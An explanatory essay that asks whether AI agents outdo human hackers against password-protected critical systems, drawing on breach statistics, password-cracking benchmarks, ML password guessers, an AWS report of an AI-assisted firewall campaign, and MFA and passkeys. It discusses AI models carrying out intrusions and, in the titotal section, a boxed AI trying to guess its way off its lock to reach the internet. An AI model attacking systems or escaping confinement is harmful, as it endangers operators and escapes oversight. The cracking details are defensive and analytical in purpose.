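# Do AI agents have an advantage over human hackers in breaking into password-protected critical systems?

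## Logins, critical systems and the hackers being compared

Water treatment, power distribution, hospital care and public payments all run on computers that operators protect with logins. Human hackers have broken into such systems for decades, and AI agents have now begun to do the same. An AI agent is a language model that runs software tools in a loop, reads the results and chooses its next step towards a goal. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign that an AI had largely carried out. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of real intrusions, treats it as the first documented case. Whether an agent has an advantage over a human hacker depends a good deal on which human it is compared with and on what a login stops.

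### What a login checks

Authentication is the check that a person or program is who it claims to be before the system gives access. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it more narrowly as the user proving possession and control of something the system has already tied to the account. This can be something the user knows (a password), has (a phone or a hardware key) or is (a fingerprint or a face). A login that asks for two or more different kinds of proof is multi-factor authentication, or MFA. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, a PIN and a password together count as one factor because both are things the user knows.

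The system checks only for evidence that somebody controls the secret. Anyone with a valid credential, meaning anything that passes the check, therefore gets the same access as its rightful owner. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge this. Their rules aim to prevent the theft of secrets but do not try to stop users from deliberately sharing them.

After a successful check, the service opens a session. The user's browser then holds a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in so they don't have to retype the password on each page. A separate process, called authorisation, determines what the user may do during the session. For example, a clerk and an administrator may both log in with valid passwords but have very different permissions.

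Temoshok and colleagues grade logins at three levels. The lowest requires one factor, and the other two require two. At the highest level, one factor must be a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device and that a fake website cannot trick the user into giving up. They describe a stronger login as one that requires attackers to have better capabilities and more resources, but this description doesn't specify which attackers have them.

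Even a strong password protects only one way into a system. The login page is a program that can contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An attacker who finds one in the right place can bypass the password check. Other software on the same machine may also accept requests from the internet and have vulnerabilities of its own. A caller with a convincing story may also persuade a help desk to reset the password.

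Suppliers give attackers more ways in. A supplier's software may have a flaw that exposes every customer's network, or the supplier may store customers' data on its own machines or have a standing connection to their systems. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party in some such way, up from 30% a year earlier. In one recent campaign, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on to the customer-database service Salesforce, and used them to copy Drift customers' data out of Salesforce without needing the customers' passwords.

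### The office network and the machinery behind it

A critical system is a computer system whose failure would interrupt an essential service. A water company or power utility can be thought of as having two networks, one behind the other. The office network in front includes email, billing and staff laptops. The network behind it contains operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run pumps, valves and breakers.

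According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), early OT was isolated, ran its own protocols and used specialised hardware. Then operators wanted business systems to read plant data and engineers wanted to work remotely, so OT adopted ordinary operating systems and network protocols and lost much of its isolation. NIST now advises operators to put a buffer zone between the office and OT networks so that no traffic passes directly between them, to give staff separate accounts for each, and to require MFA for remote access to OT. If a utility has done all this, a thief with an office password can read email but still has to get past several barriers to reach a pump, whereas at a utility without these protections the password may get the thief most of the way.

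Some plants also have wireless modems that could give attackers another way in. Between June and October 2025, Verizon counted 45,000 to 50,000 obsolete modems whose management page anyone on the internet could reach. Mining, oil and gas companies and utilities have used such modems to connect sensors and remote outposts, sometimes with the factory password still in place. Attackers have mostly wanted the modems as relays to hide the origin of attacks on other targets, but that doesn't rule out other uses.

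The two-network picture does not fit every critical system. A hospital's patient records and a benefits office's payments run on ordinary office computing, and the service stops if the server behind the login fails.

### The agent and the typical hacker

An AI agent works in a loop. An operator gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a network scanner and a web browser. The model requests a tool, an ordinary program runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text, which it uses to choose the next tool. This repeats until the model reaches the goal, gives up or exhausts its budget. A conventional attack script also works without a person, but its author fixed the steps in advance. When a server responds in a way the author did not foresee, the script stops or continues uselessly. An agent can read the unexpected response and try something else. How well it does so depends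 on the model, and models from late 2026 are far better at it than those from 2025.

The human hacker in this comparison is a criminal of low to middling skill who uses bought or free tools. Verizon's data give a fair idea of this person. Most outside attackers belong to organised criminal groups, a label Verizon applies to anyone with a systematic, repeatable process, and most want money. They can buy access from initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the entry. These brokers typically charged around $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. Once inside, the buyers run scanners to map the network and "password dumpers" to extract more credentials from the machines they control. More and more of them also install the remote-support software that IT departments use. Sophos (2026), a security company that reports on the intrusions it handles,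 found that attackers in the latest year used the same tools and methods as they had for years.

Professional testers and state teams differ from the typical criminal. A professional tester is a trained specialist whom an organisation pays to break into its own systems. A state team can spend months on one target and can afford zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker. State-affiliated groups appeared in close to 15% of the breaches in Verizon's data. An agent might outperform the typical criminal and still lose to a professional tester or a state team, so the claim that AI beats "human hackers" has little meaning unless it specifies which hackers.

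The typical hacker also automates much of the work already. A vulnerability scanner can check a long list of addresses overnight and report which ones run outdated software. A password cracker can test guesses against a stolen password file unattended. Both tools are older than language models, so automation alone is not an advantage specific to AI. Any advantage an agent has must come from the work hackers still do by hand, such as deciding which of forty scanner findings deserves an hour or fixing a tool that fails on a particular server.

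The distinction between human hackers and AI agents has begun to blur. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups against whom it had acted for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The median one sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Most of the techniques were familiar. The median technique already had 55 known programs that perform it, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations concerned a technique with one such program or none. Anthropic rated less than 1% of the 793 as a high or critical risk, though the data covers only those it caught and may miss more careful users. Some asked only for code, while others had the model carry out the steps. In this comparison, a criminal who has a chatbot tidy up a script still counts as a human hacker, while one who starts an agent and leaves the choices to it belongs on the agent's side.

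### Two arguments and four measures

One argument holds that strong authentication limits an agent just as it limits a person. Call it the login argument:

1. To pass a strong login, an attacker must hold the secret, guess it, or forge the proof that depends on it.
2. A long random password has no pattern to discover. If it contains *n* bits of randomness there are 2ⁿ equally likely values, and a brilliant guesser needs as many tries as a dull one.
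3. Forging a digital signature without the secret key takes more computation than any attacker has.
4. So an agent without the secret gets no further at a strong login than a person does.

The opposing case, the search argument, is about everything around the login:

1. A protected system usually has ways in that leave the login undefeated, among them software flaws, stolen credentials and staff whom a caller can deceive.
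2. Finding one that works is a matter of search. Most attempts fail, and each needs some attention.
3. Agents supply that attention faster and more cheaply than people, and many copies can work at once.
4. So agents will get into protected systems that a typical hacker would not have reached.

Both conclusions can be true, since the login argument concerns a single check and the search argument concerns a whole system. The login argument is almost arithmetic, except for its premise about signatures, which holds only while nobody finds a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Its main problem is that it assumes a "strong" check, and some accounts have a weaker one. Verizon reports that in one snapshot of rented cloud infrastructure, 37% of organisations had an administrator account with MFA switched off.

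The third premise of the search argument is its weakest. Its proponents have to show that an agent outpaces a person using a scanner and a password cracker, which is harder than outpacing a person without tools. They also have to show that attackers are limited by a lack of attention. That isn't true for some systems, because extra attempts don't help against a server with no usable flaw.

"Advantage" can mean four things: a better chance of success against one chosen target, less time, more targets, or lower cost. An agent can easily be better than a human on one of these and worse on another. For example, it may fail more often but cost less per successful entry. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. An attacker who doesn't care which target they break into then pays about *c*/*p* per successful entry. To use invented figures, a person who succeeds one time in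 ten at $500 a try pays $5,000 per entry, while an agent that succeeds one time in fifty at $20 a try costs $1,000 per entry.

For an attacker who wants to break into one particular waterworks, the ranking may well reverse. Success then depends on *p*, and repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent. If the waterworks has no flaw that the agent knows how to use, all fifty runs fail for the same reason. Speed matters mostly because defenders may fix the flaw or notice the intruder first. Using brokers' prices as a rough guide, an agent has to break in for less than about $700 to be cheaper than buying an ordinary account on some network, but brokers may not have access to that waterworks for sale.

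### How attackers get in today

The largest recent count of real break-ins comes from Verizon, which gathered more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the cases, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Verizon's analysis of how attackers first got in covers about 20,000 of these breaches, because it excludes those that began with an employee's mistake or abuse of access.

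| First step of the breach | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% (16% under the old categories) |
| Pretexting | not listed | 6% |

Vulnerabilities ranked first for the first time in the study's 19 years. Credential abuse fell by nine percentage points, but three of those points come from a change in classification. In this edition, Verizon began to list pretexting as a first step in break-ins. Verizon uses "phishing" for deceptive messages that don't need a live exchange, and "pretexting" for live deception, often by telephone. Suppose a caller poses as an employee who has lost a phone, persuades the help desk to reset a password, and logs in. That break-in involves both pretexting and credential abuse, and it can now count as pretexting. Without the new category, credential abuse would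 have stood at 16%, a fall of six points.

Stolen logins still matter. The figures record only the first step that investigators could determine. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method it listed. An attacker may come in through a flaw and then use passwords found along the way to move from machine to machine.

The sample also changed. SecurityWeek notes that the previous edition had 12,195 breaches, and the new one has nearly twice as many. Verizon says it added contributors and collected more data in bulk on big extortion and espionage campaigns. A campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of organisations adds hundreds of breaches with the same first step, so some of the rise from 20% to 31% may reflect the broader data collection. Sophos reports that identity-related causes, which include password guessing, phishing and other uses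 of compromised credentials, dominate first entry in its own cases. This differs less from Verizon's findings than it seems to, because phishing, pretexting and credential abuse together make up 35% in Verizon's table, slightly more than vulnerabilities.

Verizon counts an event as a breach only if somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so the 22,000 breaches would not include an attack on a critical system that stopped a pump but took no data. The way attackers first get in also varies by sector. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts vulnerabilities at 38% of first steps in manufacturing and 20% in health care, with credential abuse at 11% in both. All of these percentages are shares of successful attacks, and nobody counted the failures, so the figures cannot be used to estimate the chance of getting into a particular system.

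The DBIR cases do give a baseline for people with ordinary tools. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that they predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, and that slow patching of known flaws is the more likely reason for the rise in exploitation. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* adds that the cases also predate Anthropic's Mythos model, and predicts that later editions will show even more exploitation.

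Criminals were already asking AI for help breaking in, though. In Anthropic's misuse data, 44% of the techniques for first entry involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet phishing's share of actual breaches has barely changed in several years, and Verizon suggests that AI help may not have raised phishing's success rate against organisations. That inference is weak, because phishing's share would also stay level if breaches of every kind grew at the same rate.

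## Guessing passwords, on one account or on many

Guessing is the simplest way past a login. Its chance of success depends on whether a person chose the password or software generated it at random, and on how many guesses the attacker can make.

### Random passwords at a live login

A password of *L* characters, each drawn at random from *c* symbols, is one of *c*ᴸ equally likely possibilities. Ten characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits give 36¹⁰ possibilities, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Adding capitals raises the number of symbols to 62 and the number of possibilities to 62¹⁰, or about 8.4 × 10¹⁷. An attacker who makes *k* different guesses succeeds with probability *k*/*c*ᴸ, whatever their order.

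Online guessing means trying passwords against a live login, which can slow or block the attempts. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the guideline by Temoshok and colleagues, tells services to disable a password after at most 100 failures in a row on one account. A hundred guesses give an attacker about one chance in 37 trillion against the password drawn from 36 symbols, and one in 8.4 quadrillion against the one drawn from 62. NIST chose the limit with the much weaker six-digit one-time code in mind. A hundred guesses at such a code succeed one time in 10,000, a risk NIST weighed against the trouble of recovering a locked account.

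The rule counts consecutive failures, and NIST recommends that a service reset the count once the owner logs in, so an attacker can make 99 wrong guesses, wait for the owner's next login, and start again. If the owner logs in every day, that allows about 36,000 guesses a year, which still gives the attacker one chance in 23 trillion of guessing the password drawn from 62 symbols.

Some services don't limit guesses. *Pass2Edit*, a paper on guessing reused passwords, cites a survey in which 65% of top sites used rate limits, lockouts or similar defences. But even if a site without any of these answered 1,000 guesses a second (an invented figure), trying all 62¹⁰ passwords would take about 27 million years.

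### Stolen password files

In offline guessing, the attacker steals a service's password file and tests guesses against it on their own machines. No lockout applies, so computing power is the only limit. A careful service stores only a hash of each password, so the file rarely contains the passwords themselves. A hash is the output of a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input and is impractical to reverse. To test a guess, the attacker hashes it and looks for a match in the file.

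The hash function greatly affects how fast passwords can be guessed. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports speeds that the security company Specops measured with Hashcat, the standard cracking program. One RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, tested 219.5 billion guesses a second against MD5, an old and fast function, but only 304,800 a second against bcrypt, which was designed to be slow.

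A service can make bcrypt even slower by raising its number of rounds. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a post on Hashcat's user forum, maxdha (2025) asked why a graphics card with a benchmark speed of 294,000 guesses a second reached only about 9,900 on a real hash. The benchmark uses 32 rounds and the real hash used 1,024, which takes 32 times the work, so a drop of about this size is expected.

The table gives the time one such card needs to try every ten-character password. On average it will find the right one halfway through.

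| How the service stored the password | Guesses per second | All 36¹⁰ passwords | All 62¹⁰ passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 219.5 billion | 4.6 hours | 44 days |
| SHA-512 | 10 billion | 4.2 days | 2.7 years |
| bcrypt, 32 rounds | 304,800 | 380 years | 87,000 years |
| bcrypt, 1,024 rounds | about 9,900 | 11,700 years | 2.7 million years |

So ten random characters are not enough if the service used MD5. Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute* (2026), a security company's study of leaked passwords, reports that renting a graphics card costs between a few cents and a few dollars an hour. At one dollar an hour, the full 44-day search costs about $1,060 and the average search costs half that, which is comparable to the $700 that a broker charges for an ordinary account. An attacker who rents a hundred cards can finish the full search in eleven hours. The same hundred cards would need about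 27,000 years against bcrypt at 1,024 rounds.

Slow hashing does not protect a short, simple password, though. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 can crack an 8-digit passcode in just 3 hours* reports estimates by the company Hive Systems that twelve of these cards working together could try every eight-digit number in 15 minutes and every string of eight lower-case letters in three weeks. Eight characters of mixed letters and digits would take 62 years. These times are consistent with bcrypt at about 1,024 rounds.

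Services also add a salt, a random value that differs for each account, to each password before hashing it. Without salts, an attacker can hash a guess once and compare the result with every account in the file. Kaspersky notes that cracking a whole set this way takes little longer than cracking one password. With salts, the attacker has to hash each guess separately for every account, so testing a guess against 10,000 accounts takes 10,000 times as much work. Salts also defeat precomputed tables of hashes. They do little to protect a single targeted account, because the salt is stored next to the hash in the stolen file.

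NIST requires both salting and a suitable slow hash. It also recommends a further step that uses a secret key stored separately from the password file. A thief who has the file but not the key can't usefully test guesses.

An agent would crack passwords no faster than a person, because both would run Hashcat on the same cards. Owning the hardware that runs AI models would not help the agent's operator. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip that costs about $30,000, reached 124.4 billion MD5 guesses a second in the Specops test, a little over half the speed of the gaming card. Cracking depends on 32-bit integer arithmetic, and AI chips devote most of their circuitry to other kinds of arithmetic.

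### Passwords that people choose

The figure *c*ᴸ measures how hard a password is to guess only if all the possibilities are equally likely, and people don't choose passwords at random. Kaspersky analyzed 231 million different passwords that leaked between 2023 and 2026. More than half ended in a digit, and 12% contained something that looked like a year between 1950 and 2030. The most common run of digits was "1234". A cracking program that tries such patterns first will find most people's passwords after trying only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

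Kaspersky estimates that one RTX 5090 could crack 48% of the passwords in under a minute, 60% within an hour and 68% within a day if they were hashed with MD5. Another 23% would take more than a year. A password of 15 random lower-case letters would take the card about 240 years, but Kaspersky found that more than 20% of the 15-character passwords would take less than a minute. It credits "AI-powered smart algorithms". These are programs that have learned from earlier leaks which combinations of characters are common, and they are not agents.

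These percentages are probably somewhat high for passwords in general. Some passwords appear in plain text on criminal forums because somebody has already cracked them, so weak ones are likely to be over-represented. Kaspersky also sells a password manager, and MD5 hashes are among the easiest to crack. Extra speed cracks very few more passwords once the predictable ones have been found. In the two years after Kaspersky's 2024 study, the best gaming card became 34% faster, but the share of passwords that could be cracked within an hour rose only from 59% to 60%.

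An attacker at a live login gets perhaps 100 guesses, so the most popular passwords are the most at risk. NIST says the service must refuse any new password that appears on a list of common or leaked ones, and the list should be long enough to cover what an attacker would try before reaching the guess limit. A password used as the only authentication factor must have at least 15 characters. NIST also forbids rules that demand a digit or a special character. Such rules achieve little, perhaps because crackers already know to try characters like "@", which appears in about one in ten passwords in Kaspersky's data.

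### What machine learning adds to guessing

Intelligence could help in guessing passwords that people choose, because the order of the guesses matters a great deal. Ordinary crackers order their guesses using word lists and rules that experts wrote by hand, such as replacing "s" with "$". A machine-learning guesser learns an order from leaked passwords.

The largest gains came from knowing something about the victim, and they predate language models. In *Targeted online password guessing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built a set of statistical models called TarGuess and tested it on ten large collections of real passwords. Given some personal details and one password the victim had used elsewhere, TarGuess found the right password within 100 guesses for over 73% of normal users and over 32% of security-savvy users. That many guesses is within NIST's limit, and the chance of guessing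 a random password is one in trillions. Some of TarGuess's success comes from people who use the same password on two sites, since the first guess then works. A typical hacker can try a leaked password on other sites without any model.

For *PassGAN* (2017), Hitaj and Ateniese trained one neural network to produce password-like strings and a second to tell them from real passwords, until the first imitated real passwords well. Adding its output to Hashcat's matched 51% to 73% more passwords than Hashcat alone. PassGPT (2023) uses the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but its developers trained it only on leaked passwords. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools built by researchers, PassGPT recovered 41.9% of the passwords in a test set in a billion guesses, compared with 23.33% for the best models of PassGAN's type.

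Results like these were hard to compare because each group used its own data and settings. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt six such guessers and ran them on eight sets of leaked passwords under the same conditions, using over 15,000 hours of computing. Rule-based tools such as Hashcat were competitive on the smaller sets, and older statistical methods did well on the difficult ones. On average, the best neural guessers beat both. Only the neural guessers that build a password character by character, as PassGPT does, stayed effective on long and complex passwords.

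In the newest comparison, *PassGPT+* (September 2026), Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari took a GPT-2 already trained on English web pages and trained it further on passwords. They reasoned that people build passwords out of language, so a model already trained on language should be better at guessing them. They used passwords from RockYou, a 2009 leak, and held back 2.4 million for the test. The table shows the share of these that each program guessed.

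| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGAN | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.38% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 2.04% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 6.73% | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Hashcat matches or slightly beats the new model up to 100,000 guesses, but at ten million the model finds about a fifth more passwords. On passwords from a 2020 leak, the model kept 79% of its success rate without further training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so a larger model might widen the gap, but the table gives no evidence that one would help an attacker who has only 100 guesses and knows nothing about the victim.

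Even offline, guessing in a better order helps mainly against slow hashes. One graphics card takes nearly three hours to try a hundred million guesses against bcrypt at 1,024 rounds, so a better order saves significant time. Against MD5 it takes about half a millisecond, so the attacker can try a far longer list in a cruder order and probably finish well before a language model has written its own list.

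The gains are larger when the attacker has information about the victim. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, August 2025) presented PassLLM, which adapts open language models such as Llama and Qwen to guess passwords. Given only personal details, PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 tries, depending on the dataset. This was a relative improvement of 15% to 46% over the best earlier method, so if that method succeeded with 20% of users, PassLLM would succeed with about 23% to 29%. PassLLM's margin over its rivals was 13% to 36% when the attacker also had an old password, and 3% to 17% when the attacker had no information about the victim. Generating guesses was slow, so Zou and colleagues also built a compressed version for untargeted guessing that ran 11.5 times faster.

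A general-purpose model without this training may do much worse. In *When Intelligence Fails* (2025), Rehman, Shah and colleagues gave three models the names, birthdates and hobbies of 20,000 invented people and asked for ten likely passwords for each person. No model scored above 1.5%, while older methods scored between 17% and 31%. The test is weak evidence about current AI, because the largest model had 1.1 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model has. A program also made up the passwords, so the results may favour whichever method most resembles that program. The paper also gives two scores for the same rule-based method, 21.9% in a table and 33.07% in the text.

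None of this is specific to AI agents, since a person can run these guessers too. Anand and colleagues trained theirs in 30 hours on one cheap gaming card. An agent could make a difference in gathering information about victims. Targeted guessing needs a file on each victim, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that a language model could compile it unaided, for example by collecting posts from social media. A criminal working by hand can compile a file on one victim in an afternoon, but can't do the same for ten thousand victims.

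### One person's password from a week of chat

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, used a thought experiment in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* to argue against the idea that a much stronger AI could do better. In the thought experiment, an employee of an AI company sets a password of at most ten characters on the lock that keeps an AI off the internet, then spends a week chatting with the AI. The AI then has a month of computing time, the chat log and a single guess.

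For ten-character passwords of letters and numbers, titotal's estimate of roughly 10¹⁴ possibilities is too low. That is about the count for lower-case letters alone (26¹⁰, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴). Adding digits raises it to 3.7 × 10¹⁵, and adding capitals as well raises it to 8.4 × 10¹⁷. One of titotal's sample passwords has a capital, so the last figure is the right one, about 8,400 times the estimate. The correction helps titotal's case only a little, because the employee probably didn't pick the password at random.

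titotal accepts that the AI can do better than blind chance. It can start from leaked passwords and adjust the probability of each candidate as it chats with an employee. For example, if the employee writes like a native English speaker, the password is more likely to contain English words. But to make these adjustments exactly, the AI has to know, for each candidate, how likely the employee would be to type a given message if that were their password. That takes a model of the employee's brain. titotal imagines a crude one, with 100 billion neurons that are either on or off. Even if only 1% of them can differ from a standard template, there are 2 to the power of a billion possible states. The message also depends on the employee's surroundings, since an irritable reply may come from an irritable character or from a car alarm that woke them up. Approximations would tell the AI the employee's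 likely age and education, but titotal expects them to reveal little more.

This part of the argument overstates what a guesser needs. The AI only has to put the right password at the top of its list, which doesn't require computing exact probabilities. TarGuess and PassLLM rank passwords quite well without simulating anybody's brain, although they have 100 tries and work from personal details or an old password.

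titotal's other example is more convincing. Suppose the AI finds a note from which it learns that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. There are only so many names for cats, so computing power is no longer the difficulty. But a week of chat about other things has almost no connection with the name, and in titotal's version the family adopted the cat from somebody else, who may have named it. The AI lacks a fact, and it can't calculate a fact that its evidence doesn't contain. For a random password the same point is exact. Ten characters from 62 symbols carry about 59.5 bits of information. If the chat supplies none of them, the chance of a correct first guess stays at one in 8.4 × 10¹⁷ after a month of computing or a million years of it.

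One commenter objected that the claim depended heavily on the words "using my chatlog alone". People build computer systems full of bugs, and an AI trying to get in can look for one. More generally, the commenter argued, a proof that something is intractable holds only within its own model of the attack, so the AI "must find a way to step outside of your model". One example was the timing attack, in which the time a real machine takes to run a cipher can reveal the key, even though the cipher may be provably secure on paper.

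*Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026) examines attackers who have learned a password's length or some of its characters, perhaps by watching someone type or listening to the keys. As the title indicates, knowing one character can double their success rate.

titotal agreed that hacking the lock would be the smarter choice, and said that the password was only meant as an example of something an AI would want to do and could not. But titotal refused to accept the general reply as an argument. Suppose somebody claims that an AI in a box could kill everyone on Earth within a minute by means of a gamma-ray burst. A physicist shows that this is impossible, and the answer comes back that the AI is cleverer than the physicist and would think of something else. No proof could ever meet that answer. Some tasks really are impossible, titotal says, and anyone who believes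 that a workable plan exists has to show it.

That demand seems reasonable for world-ending plans, but attackers have already met it for password-protected systems. Nearly a third of the breaches in Verizon's count began with a software flaw, and an attacker who uses one may never need to guess a password. So titotal is right about the password, but as the commenter says, that doesn't settle whether an attacker can get in.

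Another reader of the post recalled trying to guess a password on about ten occasions and twice getting it right on the first attempt. The reader acknowledged that such stories are subject to selection bias, and asked instead whether the owner of at least one important password somewhere might have chosen it predictably.

### Many targets instead of one

Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of getting into each of *n* targets, and the results are independent. The chance of failing on all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, an attacker who tries 693 targets has about an even chance of getting into at least one. With 10,000 targets, that chance is 99.995%, and the attacker can expect to get into about ten.

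Real targets aren't equally weak. One firewall may still have its factory password while the next has a random one. If the chances of success vary but still average 0.1%, the probability of at least one success is the same as with equal chances, or higher. A shared cause of failure can lower that probability. If every target runs the same software and its maker starts to enforce a blocklist, all 10,000 attempts may fail.

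Limits on failed logins don't help much either, since NIST's limit of 100 failures applies to each account separately. In password spraying, an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts or devices, so no single account comes close to the limit. A company can notice a stranger trying all its accounts in turn, but the attack is much harder to notice when the accounts belong to thousands of unconnected organisations, each of which sees only a handful of failures.

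An attacker who wants to break into one particular utility has far fewer accounts to try than one who will accept any target. Password spraying at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed.

### The FortiGate campaign

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker of this sort. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and FortiGates are firewalls, devices that stand between an organisation's network and the internet. From 11 January to 18 February 2026, the Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGates in over 55 countries. AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a small group with low to medium skill, probably motivated by money.

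AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker's tools searched the internet for devices with an exposed management page and tried commonly reused passwords on them. The devices the attacker got into had weak passwords and no MFA. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the victims had little else in common.

AWS does not say how many devices the attacker tried, so we can't calculate *p*. If *p* were 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 600,000 attempts to get into 600 devices. The successes weren't fully independent, because some of the devices were in clusters that suggested a single large organisation or a company that manages firewalls for its customers.

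Criminals did not need AI to try common passwords on a long list of addresses, because an ordinary script can do it. AI seems to have mattered more for the work before and after. A firewall's configuration file contains a map of the network and passwords that an attacker can recover, and the attacker used AI-written scripts to decrypt and sort several hundred of these files. AI also produced the scanning tools, the dashboards and step-by-step attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. In one case the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. At several organisations the attacker then copied the complete database of staff credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which attackers often do before demanding a ransom.

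The attacker's own notes record repeated failures because services were patched, ports were closed, or the flaw didn't apply to that version of the system. In the notes on one victim, the attacker concluded that the main targets were "well-protected". The attacker could not repair a failed exploit or improvise when the plan no longer matched the network, and usually moved on to a weaker target. AWS could follow this closely because the attacker had left the plans, the tools and the victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach.

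AWS concludes that such a campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, but this is an expert judgement with no comparison group. A patient criminal with a scanner and a list of common passwords could perhaps have opened many of the same firewalls without AI, but would have taken far longer to sort the files and write the tools. The campaign is also weak evidence about agents because, in AWS's account, a human hacker ran the operation and used the models for code and advice.

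The failures are the part of this account most likely to become outdated. Agents have improved since February 2026 at work such as reading an error message and fixing the exploit that caused it, so an agent with a current model might have got further inside some of those networks. It would still have done no better than the attacker against a firewall with a long random password.

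## What multi-factor login and passkeys stop

The firewalls in the FortiGate campaign required only a password, so one correct guess was enough. If they had required a second proof of identity, the attacker would also have needed something from the administrator's phone or key ring. How much that limits an attacker depends mostly on whether the attacker can trick the administrator into handing it over.

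### One-time codes and push approvals

The most familiar kinds of MFA add a one-time code or a push approval to a password. A service can send the code by text message or email, or an app on the user's phone can calculate it. When the user sets up the app, the service and the phone store the same secret. At login, both run the secret and the current time through a hash function and keep six digits of the output, so they get the same code without communicating. The code usually changes every 30 seconds.

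A code stops most attacks that rely on the password alone. A criminal who guesses a common password, or tries one leaked from another site, still has to guess the code, and NIST's limit on failed attempts makes a correct guess very unlikely.

But a code typed into a fake site still works on the genuine one. Suppose a criminal builds a copy of a utility's login page and sends an engineer a link to it. When the engineer types a password, the copy passes it to the genuine site within a second. The genuine site then requires a code, so the copy shows the engineer the same prompt. The engineer types in the code from their phone, the copy passes it on, and the genuine site opens a session for the criminal. The code's short lifetime offers little protection, because the relay takes only a second or two. Security specialists call this an adversary-in-the-middle attack.

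A push approval has the same weakness. The service sends a notification asking the user to approve the login, and an engineer who has just typed a password expects that notification. A criminal who already has the password can also skip the false page and send repeated prompts, hoping that the user eventually taps "approve" to make them stop. Codes sent by text message are also vulnerable to SIM swaps. Computer Weekly's *NCSC heralds end of passwords for consumers and pushes secure passkeys* explains that criminals move the victim's phone number to their own SIM card and receive the codes directly.

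### A passkey login, step by step

A passkey replaces the code with a digital signature. It is one type of credential under FIDO2, a set of open login standards that also covers hardware security keys.

At registration, the user's phone or laptop generates two linked numbers for that one service, a private key and a public key. The device keeps the private key and sends the public key to the service. It also records the service's domain, the part of a web address that identifies the site. A later login then goes like this:

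1. The service sends the browser a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser notes the address of the site it is actually connected to, and asks the device for a passkey that belongs to that domain.
3. The user unlocks the passkey with a PIN, fingerprint or face. The device checks this itself and sends neither the PIN nor the fingerprint to the service.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the site's address.
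5. The service checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the challenge and the address are the right ones, and opens a session.

An eavesdropper who records the signature can't reuse it, because the next login has a different challenge. The service's file is also of little use to a thief, because it contains public keys and the thief would have to calculate the private keys from them. The *WebAuthn Developer Guide* from Yubico, which makes hardware keys, describes such credentials as resistant to phishing, replay and server breaches.

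If the engineer follows the criminal's link again, the browser asks for a passkey that belongs to the false site's domain, and the device has none. Authsignal, a company that sells login software, points out that the device then returns nothing, so the criminal has nothing to relay. Forwarding the genuine site's challenge doesn't help, because the browser still reports the address it is really connected to. Even an engineer who believes the false page has no code to read out or type in. The engineer no longer has to judge whether the site is genuine, because the browser compares the two domain names and stops the login if even one letter is wrong.

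### The NCSC's comparison

In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a paper comparing FIDO2 credentials with traditional MFA for personal accounts. According to the NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, the agency's analysts examined which attacks work at each stage of a credential's life: creation, storage, use, synchronisation, revocation and recovery. They concentrated on the attacks criminals most often use against individuals, which are phishing, credential reuse and session hijacking.

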